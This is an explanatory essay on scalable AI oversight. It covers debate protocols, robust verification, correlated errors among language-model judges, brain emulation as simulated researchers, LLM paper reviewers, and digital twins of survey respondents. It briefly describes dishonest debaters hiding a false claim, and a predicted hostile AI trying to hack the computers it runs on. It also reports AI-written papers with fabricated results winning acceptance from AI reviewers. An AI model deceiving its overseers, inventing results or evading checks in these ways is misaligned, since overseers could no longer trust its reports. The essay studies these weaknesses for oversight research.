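In AI safety, "debate" means that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses debate to check long procedures that depend on human judgment. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI follows a written plan that calls for many judgments, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

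People disagree about such things, so the theorem models human judgment as a stochastic oracle, which answers each question yes with a fixed probability, independently each time it is asked.

The theorem also requires a limit on how sensitive the procedure is. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most ε always changes the probability of the final output by less than K × ε. Any procedure with T steps meets this condition for some K proportional to T, which gives the nε bound again, but K can be much smaller. K is about 1 for a procedure that asks one rater one question, however many other steps it has. For a majority vote of 101 answers that are each close to a coin toss, K is about 8. For a chain of 1,000 near-certain checks that must all succeed, K is about 1,000.

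One debater, here called the proposer, claims that the procedure says yes at least two thirds of the time. The challenger disputes this. They then go through the procedure together, and at each step:

1. The proposer states the probability that the next result is yes, given the results so far.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of the debaters so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random, so is the result.
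3. The step comes out as yes if this shared random number is no higher than the stated probability, and as no otherwise.
4. The challenger can let the step stand, or end the debate by objecting to the stated probability.

If the challenger never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict. If it objects, the judge ignores everything else and puts the disputed question to human raters many times. Suppose the proposer has said that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study. The proposer wins if the share of raters who find one is within 1/(4d) of three quarters, where d is 150 × K, rounded up, and loses otherwise.

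An honest challenger will almost always catch a probability that is off by 3/(4d) or more. The uncaught errors have the same effect as running the procedure with an oracle whose probabilities are all within 1/d of the true ones. The Lipschitz condition then limits their combined effect to K/d, which is at most 1/150, however many steps the procedure has.

If the side with the correct answer argues honestly, the verdict is right at least three fifths of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to 99%.

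The debaters argue only about the probability of each answer, and the shared random number determines which one is used, so no one needs to know what a particular person would have said on a particular day.

#### The price of a dispute

To settle an objection, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to a single question. With K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs about 20 million answers to measure the probability to within 1/600. With K = 10, the judge needs about 2 billion.

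These numbers come from the published proof, which may be wasteful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version with different constants, and recommend trusting those constants if in doubt. But the number of answers needed will grow with K² whatever the constants are, because measuring a probability twice as precisely takes four times as many answers.

People could instead answer every question in the procedure once. With the published constants, debate needs fewer human answers than that only if the procedure has more than 20 million questions, even when K is 1. For a chain of checks that must all succeed, K grows with the length of the chain, so debate always needs more human answers than the checks themselves.

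The debaters also have to predict people very accurately. An honest proposer estimates each probability to within 1/(8d), or 1/1,200 when K is 1, by predicting how humans would answer. In effect, each debater contains a simulated panel of raters accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether rougher knowledge of human judgment would be enough.

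#### Independent answers

Ben would remember the question, so nobody could ask it 20 million times and get independent answers from him. The caffeine example avoids this problem by using many raters. The probability is then the share of a group that would say yes, so the debaters only need to know how the group is divided on each question.

Restarting copies of Ben from one scan would not work as well, because they would all start in the mood he was in when he was scanned. If the engineers had scanned him on a permissive morning, a proposer who correctly stated Ben's long-run probability of 0.6 would lose.

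The theorem also treats the oracle's judgments as correct by definition. If nine raters in ten overlook a certain kind of flaw, the debate will reproduce their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### Procedures that survive wrong answers

Debate works only if two AI systems have similar ability and one of them argues honestly. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this, and look for ways to check a single AI, called the prover.

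*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved a known obstacle to checking procedures that consult a random oracle, which gives unpredictable answers but always the same answer to the same question. For some of these procedures, no checker can verify the result with substantially fewer questions to the oracle than the procedure itself asks. This is true even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds and a cheating prover has limited computing power.

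Suppose two oracles differ in their answer to one question, chosen at random from a million. A checker who asks a thousand questions will almost certainly miss the difference. If the procedure's result depends on that one answer, the checker can't tell a true claim from a false one. In a debate, the opposing AI can point to the false answer, but a checker facing a single prover has to find it alone.

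Chen and colleagues avoid the obstacle by considering only procedures that can tolerate some wrong answers. They call a procedure ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (Here ε is a share of the answers, not an error in each answer's probability.) Changing one answer may change which questions come later, and the output must stay the same even then.

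In the most efficient version of the scheme, the prover runs the whole procedure and lists every question and answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that the prover can't change any entry later. The prover then uses standard cryptography to prove that the procedure gives the claimed output if the listed answers are correct. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and compares each answer with a real human judgment.

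Suppose a procedure's output stays the same as long as no more than a fraction ε of its answers are false. If more are false, a random check of 2/ε answers has at most a 1/e² chance, or about 14%, of finding no errors. For a procedure that tolerates 1% wrong answers, that means 200 checks, whether it involves ten thousand questions or ten million. About 460 checks would reduce the chance of finding no errors to 1%.

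This scheme needs far fewer than 20 million answers, but it assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose Ben gives his usual answer to each question only 75% of the time. When the checker repeats a question, Ben has to match his earlier answer, and he does so only 62.5% of the time. Even an honest list is therefore practically certain to fail at least one of 200 checks.

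Chen and colleagues suggest making a procedure more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Taking the majority of repeated answers from Ben would also help with his inconsistency. If each entry is the majority of 51 independent answers, two such majorities agree 99.99% of the time, and an honest list fails only about 2% of the time. The 200 checks then take 10,200 answers. No number of repetitions would settle a question on which Ben is evenly split, so the procedure would need to avoid such questions or not depend on their answers. Nobody has yet established which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, which Chen and colleagues list as an open question.

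### Arguments that hinge on a single claim

Debate also has trouble with fragile procedures. A debater often defends a claim by splitting it into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to attack. A dishonest debater can split the claim so that exactly one part is false and nobody can find it. Suppose the debater claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both sides that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but identifying it would mean factoring the number, which is beyond any known method.

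In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing the opponent's task. The opponent assigns a probability to each claim instead of finding the false one, and the first debater has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. If one of a hundred claims is false and neither side knows which, the opponent can give each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever claim the first debater picks, that estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so the debater gains little by attacking it.

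An honest debater can be sure of winning only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that has since been corrected.

Unlike the Lipschitz condition, stability must hold even if the errors depend on one another in the most damaging way. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the argument is that most studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the most damaging pattern is for a quarter of them to be wrong at once 4% of the time and none to be wrong otherwise. The conclusion is then wrong at most 4% of the time, which is four times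 the error rate of a single study, so ρ is 4.

An argument that needs 100 claims to be true is most likely to fail when errors are spread out, unlike a majority vote, which is most vulnerable to errors that cluster. If the errors never coincide, a 1% chance of error in each claim can make the argument fail every time, so ρ is 100.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same kind of argument. The proposer splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, for example, a single error would reverse the conclusion, and the challenger would have to check all 50. Otherwise, the challenger picks one part at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the proposer must defend it in the same way. After a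 fixed number of levels, a person judges the one small claim that remains.

If the original claim is false, each random pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false part. Suppose ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, with each claim splitting into 99 parts. That produces 970,299 small claims at the bottom, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false one. About 290 debates, with one human judgment each, would expose a false claim 99% of the time. The challenger doesn't need to know which parts are false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the 2025 method's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average.

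Li and colleagues also proved that no method that only asks for human judgments can do much better. The number of judgments has to grow in proportion to ρ multiplied by itself once for each level. Better-designed debates therefore can't fix an argument that depends on thousands of simulated judgments all being right. The proposer has to find a less fragile argument for the same conclusion, if one exists.

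Relying on fewer human judgments also limits accumulated error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. In principle, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough for a computation of s elementary logical operations, which is 33 bits for a billion operations. If a simulated judge misreads each bit with a probability of 0.1%, the nε bound limits the effect on the verdict to 3.3%. Like the method of Li and colleagues, this one depends on the judge getting the inspected points right.

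### Copies that share their mistakes

Having several simulated judges vote at each step can protect a fragile procedure, but it helps less the more mistakes they share. In the plan with 1,000 steps and a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each, a majority vote of three independent judges would reduce the risk of failure from 63% to 0.3%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the risk stays at 63%. Even if they share only a tenth of their mistakes, it is about 10%.

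Whether errors are independent also matters for a single decision. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If their errors are identical, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

Copies of one person are likely to share some errors but not others. Suppose Ben is always wrong about 5% of questions, because of gaps in his knowledge, and has a random 5% chance of error on the rest. One copy is wrong 9.75% of the time. A majority vote of five copies is wrong 5.1% of the time, and a vote of a million copies would still be wrong 5% of the time. Voting removes almost all the random errors and none of the fixed ones. Chaos and noise in Ben's brain add only random errors, as long as they act separately in each copy.

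Language models acting as judges make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

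To express how much the judges overlap, Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. As the number of judges k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

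All nine judges were wrong about the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best judge clearly beat the majority. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

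Some errors overlap because some questions are hard for everyone, but in the main test Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of the shortfall to difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. Human annotators' errors were also more varied, with comparable figures of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across the three tasks.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten freely available models. Together they were worth 3.51 independent votes on the main test and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that compares AI answers, including on safety. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models therefore reduces the overlap in errors but leaves much of it.

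These measurements weaken the case for using repetition to make a procedure robust. Rephrasing a question, as Chen and colleagues suggest, works only if the new wording leads to new errors, and in Kohli's tests the number of independent votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across three prompts. Asking several people is more promising, but a developer who replaces them with several language models loses much of the benefit.

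A judge can also share mistakes with the AI it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' true accuracy on test questions with their accuracy when graded against another model's answers. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In some cases it greatly overrated models from its own developer. A judge is least likely to catch an error when the AI it oversees comes from the same model family, and adding more judges from that family would only make the wrong verdict look better supported.

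## What must be preserved in a simulated researcher who thinks for weeks?

If other people can check the result, a simulated researcher only has to be good at research and doesn't need to find the same proof the real person would have. But if people will accept a conclusion because a particular person reached it, the simulation has to preserve how that person learns and weighs arguments, so that it reaches each possible conclusion about as often as that person would. Even then, the person might not endorse every conclusion they could have reached.

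### Ways to simulate long work

The most direct proposal is to scan the brains of trusted researchers and run the copies faster than real time. A copy that ran 100 times faster than a brain would do six weeks of thinking in about ten hours. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents this as a way to speed up AI safety research, with the hope that a copy of a human would be easier to trust than a language model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues, however, that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI and will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that researchers would have to build partial emulations first, and that AI developers could use these to make more capable systems.

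Hubinger and colleagues would instead ask a predictive model what a researcher would write after working for a long time. The wording of the request matters a lot. When they gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote a general essay about how complicated the problem is. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it at least seemed to attempt a solution. A much better predictor could be dangerous, because the more impressive the requested research is, the more likely an AI would have written it. The model might then predict the work of a hostile AI instead of a person's.

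Other proposals divide the work into stages. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has discussed a simulated researcher who receives notes from an earlier copy, spends perhaps two weeks studying and improving them, and passes them on to a fresh copy. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a similar chain to choose an AI's goal. A real person receives a file of random text and has a day to reply. The AI then estimates what the person would have replied if the file had contained a question, such as what goal the AI should pursue. The person can reply with notes and a request to be asked a new question at the start of the same day, so the chain can continue for as many simulated days as they want. The AI adopts the goal produced at the end of the chain. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists this as one way to carry out a "long reflection", an extended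 period of thinking about values.

### How far brain emulation has come

In late 2026, researchers were still far from emulating a human brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known their wiring since 1986, but AI Impacts noted in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) describes some progress since then. Simulated worms now reproduce particular behaviors, and models of the fly brain correctly predict how some of its circuits work.

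In March 2026, a San Francisco company called Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms itself. Software based on the wiring of 139,255 neurons in a real fly's brain controls its body in a physics simulator. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. It therefore wouldn't learn anything even if it ran for a simulated month.

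Realistic behavior is also weak evidence that a model works like the original brain. *The digital sphinx* (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically. Since worms have no legs, this can't show that the model captured how an animal's brain controls walking. A copy of a researcher might likewise hold a convincing conversation because of its training, but still think about a new problem quite differently from the original.

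The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped at the level of individual synapses is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. By 2025 they had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing a neuron cost about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

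A wiring diagram doesn't fully determine how neurons behave, so researchers also need recordings of the neurons' activity. No method can yet record more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons to test feasibility and didn't copy any particular person's brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It is still unclear whether this is feasible or how useful the model would be.

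### Copying how a person learns

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. A simulated researcher has a similar problem with new ideas. Suppose developers train a program on everything a researcher named Chloe has written. After two weeks on a new project, she will be thinking about things that aren't in those writings. To simulate her accurately at that point, the program has to imitate how she changes her mind as well as what she already thinks.

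*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that imitation can't provide this continual learning. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas Chloe's brain keeps changing. The only practical way to find out what a learning system will know after millions of steps is to run those steps. The learning then comes from the code that updates the weights, and imitation contributes little.

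One reply is that developers could still use imitation to choose the learning system, by searching a large family of learning rules for one that responds to new experiences as Chloe does. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* sketches a plan to imitate a person who is also learning, using recordings of the person's brain activity to make the task easier. Developers would first give the program very recent recordings, which make the person's next action almost obvious, and then older and older ones, so that the program had to predict more for itself.

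According to the same post, even a successful copy would tend to drift away from the original over time and would have to keep studying her to know what she wants. For very long runs, it isn't clear what a correct imitation would be, because no one has ever spent a thousand years on a problem.

### How two faithful runs can reach different conclusions

Chaos and noise would soon make even a perfect copy of Chloe diverge from the original. Over a long project the differences can grow, because each idea affects what she reads, tries and notices next.

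Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chloe has 40 working days to study how to detect lies told by AI systems. Each morning she chooses whether to spend the day inspecting a model's internal workings or cross-examining it. If she chose by tossing a coin, she would usually divide her time fairly evenly, and she would spend 32 or more days on a single approach only about once in 5,500 runs.

But people often continue with what they have already started. Suppose the chance that Chloe chooses an approach is proportional to the number of days she has already spent on it, plus one. The odds are even on the first morning. If she examines internal workings that day, the odds of her doing so again are 2 to 1, and after another such day they are 3 to 1. In this model, called a Pólya urn, every division of the 40 days between the two approaches is equally likely. Chloe spends 32 or more days on a single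 approach in 44% of runs, and in 74% of runs she spends most of her time on the approach she chose the first morning.

Two copies with exactly Chloe's habits could therefore write very different reports, and so could the real Chloe if someone could restart her. As with Ben's permissive mornings, a simulation can have the right odds for each day taken alone and still have the wrong odds for the project as a whole. For example, a simulation that tossed a coin every morning would almost never produce the one-sided projects that are common for Chloe.

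Moral questions may work the same way, if the examples she considers first affect which principles later seem obvious to her. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, its author doubts that one person's values always settle in the same place and guesses that the outcome depends on the person's environment.

### Results people can check and results they take on trust

If Chloe's copy proves a theorem, other people can check the proof, so it doesn't matter whether she would have found it herself. Divergence between runs even helps. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a proof and the runs vary independently, 60 runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If brains were perfectly predictable, 60 copies with the same starting state and task would all succeed or all fail.

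Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this approach can go very far. People know how to formally verify almost none of the things they would want from a powerful AI, and a proof checker may have flaws that a hostile author could exploit. Experiments are a partial exception because other people can repeat them, but those people may still have to trust Chloe's judgment about whether an experiment measured the right thing.

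Some questions have no such test. Suppose a company trusts Chloe's judgment and asks her how its AI should weigh users' privacy against public safety. After six weeks of thought, she would put privacy first in 60% of restarts, put safety first in 30%, and decide in the other 10% that privacy hardly matters. A simulation that always put privacy first would hide how unsettled her judgment is, but an exactly faithful one would have a 10% chance of giving the company an answer that Chloe might find appalling today.

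Whether Chloe would endorse that answer depends on when someone asks her. After six weeks, each copy will probably endorse its own conclusion. Today's Chloe might reject even a good conclusion because she hasn't followed the argument for it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that people usually endorse the way their values change. A commenter replied that this is mostly because people judge the change by their new values, and could imagine hundreds of years of such changes producing a future self who would horrify their present self. The company could let Chloe study the reasoning behind every conclusion before she judges it, but a bad argument that persuaded her copy might persuade her too. The company can safely use any run if she would accept all the conclusions after careful study, but relying on a single run is risky if she would reject some of them.

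The real Chloe takes the same gamble whenever she thinks about a hard question. Kosoy makes a similar point about AI safety research. If a reliable imitation of today's researchers would end up with a bad solution, the researchers themselves probably would too. This argument is strong only if the simulated researchers work under similar conditions. The real Chloe argues with colleagues and hears about new results, while a chain of her copies has only her own notes. Kosoy suggests simulating a group of people instead, but not the whole world, because the simulation might then include someone building a dangerous AI whose output could end up in the answer.

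### Parallel runs, votes and resets

Running many copies is one way to reduce the risk. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting a problem into parts and making a separate short prediction for each, partly because a shorter prediction leaves less time for a hostile AI to appear in the predicted future. But some research can't be split this way. If an idea takes Chloe six weeks to develop, six copies of her working for a week each may never reach it.

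The copies also can't simply build on one another's results. A model given a year's worth of research that appeared overnight may infer that an AI wrote it and start predicting that AI's output. Each extra run adds another chance of predicting a hostile AI.

The company could compare the conclusions of many runs to learn whether Chloe's answer depends on chance events during a run. If 20 runs disagree about privacy, the company knows that the question is unsettled and can consult more people. If they all agree, it can be more confident, although a conclusion that she reaches in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

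A vote would throw away much of this information. As with Ben's copies, it would favor Chloe's most common conclusion without removing her blind spots. A run that predicts a hostile AI might also do harm before anyone counts the votes, for example by trying to hack the computers it runs on.

Frequent resets keep each copy close to the Chloe whom people know, because no copy has spent months alone with a problem. However, the notes can still drift. If they record how many days she has spent on each approach to detecting lies, and every new copy uses those numbers to choose what to do next, she will divide her time just as unevenly as she would without resets. Deleting the notes would prevent this but also erase her progress. Resets also take time, since each new copy has to catch up. If that takes one of its two weeks, the copy loses half its working time, and this share may rise as the notes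 get longer.

A long chain also gives rare accidents many chances to happen. Critics of QACI pointed out that on one of the simulated days the person might be hit by a truck, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send nonsense to the next stage. Leake suggested asking 1,000 copies slightly different questions at each stage and discarding garbled replies. This would deal with such accidents, but not with a strange idea that persuaded most of the copies. Leake thought this unlikely but had no other answer to it.

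### Language models as reviewers of research

Reading and comparing dozens of long reports takes a long time, so developers might give the job to language models. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) tested how well models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the paper's 2026 revision, a single model played three reviewers, the authors who answered them, and the chair who summarized the reviews. The system accepted a paper if its average score was at least 6 out of 10.

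They first tried this on 50 papers that the conference had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. GPT-5.5 matched the real decision for 80% of the papers, Gemini-3.1-Pro for 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 66%, where guessing would get 50%. The models' scores correlated with those of human reviewers at 0.53, 0.59 and 0.40 respectively. The models had an easier task than the two human committees at NeurIPS in 2021, which agreed on 77% of decisions. All the rejected papers in the models' test had human scores of 4 or less and all the accepted ones had at least 6, so few of the decisions were close.

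Li and colleagues then had AI write a paper on the same topic as each of 100 human papers. The AI ran no experiments and made up plausible results, which could not claim a larger improvement over earlier methods than the matching human paper did. The simulated reviewers accepted 56% to 71% of the AI papers, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 49% of the human ones. A reviewer who only reads a report therefore can't confirm that an experiment worked, and someone has to repeat the experiment.

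People with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI paper in 33%. The test was small, with two judgments per pair, and it used the pairs in which the models had most strongly favored the AI paper, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the human papers in general.

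Writing style seems to explain part of the models' preference. When a language model rewrote 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

The models also scored papers about the failures and risks of AI systems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. Revising the papers didn't reliably help. After five rounds of changes based on the reviews, GPT-5.5's average score for a group of them had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75. If a model with this bias were used to select which of Chloe's reports to pass on to her next copy, it would be less likely to select a report that a method for detecting lies doesn't work than an equally good report that the method works. Over many stages, the chain's conclusions could become more and more optimistic even if every copy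 of Chloe were perfectly faithful.

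## How closely do language models match a specific person or a population?

Language models are fairly good at predicting how people in general will answer a question, but much worse at predicting how a particular person will differ from the average. They do better when they have detailed information about that person on a closely related topic. Chaos can't explain most of their errors, because most of the individual differences they miss are still there when researchers ask the same people again weeks later.

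### How to build a digital twin

Developers usually simulate a real person by prompting a language model rather than training one. They collect information about the person, put it into the prompt, and tell the model to answer new questions as that person would.

Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of the 2,058 Americans in their survey. They set aside the questions people would later answer a second time, and turned each person's other answers into a text that listed each question, its options and the person's choice. The text covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, and attitudes to money and risk. The researchers gave it to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had the model answer the questions they had set aside.

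In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer with a synthetic voice talk with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script about the person's life and opinions and added its own follow-up questions. A language model then received the transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The real people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

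The first results looked very good. In the original 2024 version of the interview study, which Toubia and colleagues mention, the twins were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Toubia and colleagues' own twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when they answered again.

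### When the average answer scores just as well

A program can score well on these ratios without using any information about the individual, so a ratio of nearly nine tenths doesn't mean that a twin captures nearly nine tenths of a person. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate the risk of a request from 0 to 100 and give it 80, 60 and 70. A program that predicts 70 for all three is wrong by 6.7 points on average, so it scores 93.3% if near misses earn partial credit. If each rater's second rating differs from the first by 5 points on average, the second ratings score 95%. The program is then 98% as accurate as the raters are at repeating their own answers.

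Similarly, in the real data, random guessing scored 59.2% on Toubia and colleagues' questions, or 72% of people's own consistency. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test and added a program that predicts each person's answers by averaging the other participants' answers. It reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%.

Correlations can mislead in the same way. Almost everyone thinks deleting a company's backups is riskier than renaming a file. A program based only on this shared opinion will still make predictions that correlate with Ben's answers across questions. Ahn and colleagues calculated this correlation for another set of twins and found an average of 0.35, compared with 0.42 when they used the average of other people's answers as the prediction. A better test compares people on a single question, for example by checking whether the twins predict that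 Ben will rate a request lower than Chloe does.

### What makes one person's answers different

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract the average answer to each question before scoring a twin. The remainder is the person's deviation from that average, which combines the three sources of disagreement described earlier: a general tendency to answer high or low, a lasting reaction to the particular question, and noise. The first two make up the stable signal.

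Suppose the average risk rating for a request is 60. Ben tends to rate everything 5 points higher than other people do, and he rates this kind of request another 15 points higher because it worries him more. Today he happens to rate it 8 points lower than he usually would, so his answer is 60 + 5 + 15 − 8 = 72. A twin without information about that day should predict 80.

The repeated answers in Toubia and colleagues' survey allow an estimate of each part's size. Across 49 questions, with answers typically about four weeks apart, noise made up 38.8% of the variation in people's deviations and the stable signal made up 61.2%. General tendencies contributed only 6.4 percentage points of the stable signal. The other 54.8 came from people's reactions to particular questions, so knowing that Ben is cautious helps very little in predicting how he will judge a given request.

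The twins captured little of this. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the twins' predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The twins explained 5.28% of the variation in people's deviations. A predictor that captured everything stable about each person would explain 61.2%, the retest ceiling. Even a perfect simulation whose answers varied at random as much as the real person's would explain about 37% (0.612²).

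The same analysis gave similar results on three other datasets. The first is from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which compared Toubia and colleagues' participants with their digital twins in new studies. The second, SocSci210, combines 210 social science experiments. The third consists of four questions from ANES, a survey of American voters, with predictions by GPT-3, a much older model.

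| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation in deviations explained by the model | Spread of the model's answers, as a share of the human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% | 58% |
| Peng and colleagues | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% | 63% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% | 49% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% | 99% |

Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model every time. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the average is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, while the model has to estimate it without them. But the model's errors about averages explain little of its weakness on individuals. In Peng and colleagues' data, correcting for these errors raised the explained variation only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

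The small amount of variation that the twins explain is specific to the people they simulate. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person in Peng and colleagues' studies with someone else's twin, the explained variation fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04% in all 10,000 random reassignments.

#### Missing information or unused information?

As a benchmark, a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable question-specific signal in Toubia and colleagues' survey, compared with about 10% for the twins. The earlier answer missed the rest only because it contained noise. The twins did somewhat better on people's general tendencies, recovering about a third.

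One possible reason is that the twins' prompts contained nothing relevant to most of the questions. On ten questions about whether people supported particular policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation in deviations. On 29 questions about other matters it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's lasting reactions to those questions varied almost as much. The prompts included each person's political party and ideology, which probably helped with the policy questions. A personality test is less likely to reveal how someone will react to a puzzle about probabilities.

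But the model also seems to have missed some available information. Ahn and colleagues applied ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records and explained 15.4% of the variation, nearly three times as much as the twins did. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to each question, which showed which facts about a person mattered. Even so, it left about three quarters of the stable signal unexplained, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

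Longer descriptions help, but not very much. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the explained variation was 0.1% with no personal information in the prompt, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with the full record. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) reorganized the records of 100 of Toubia and colleagues' participants into profiles of each person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. This raised the accuracy of two small GPT-5.4 models by about 1.2 percentage points. The gain came mostly from the section on preferences and was concentrated in questions about whether to buy products at given prices. Letting the model that wrote the profiles draw bolder conclusions about people had no clear benefit.

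### Answers that vary too little

Members of simulated groups often agree with one another too much. In three of the four datasets in the table, the typical spread of the model's answers to a question was about half to two thirds of the human spread. The exception, ANES, had only four questions.

Twins that always give their best guess leave out noise, which would narrow their answers, but not this much. If 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations is stable, twins that captured all of it and had no noise would show about 78% of the human spread (the square root of 0.612). Toubia and colleagues' twins showed 58%.

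Most of the differences between the twins also don't correspond to differences between the real people, because the twins' deviations are only weakly related to those people's deviations.

When simulated answers vary too little, treatments can also look more effective than they are. Researchers commonly measure a treatment's effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them, so halving the spread doubles the apparent effect for the same difference between groups. Park and colleagues found that, across five experiments, twins built from demographics overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and that adding interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9. A company using such twins to test a warning label for its AI product could greatly overestimate how much the label changes people's behavior.

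#### Wider answers, worse likenesses

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) can restore the spread of answers without making the twins more like the people they represent. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and tested it on their new studies. Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of the model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variation in deviations.

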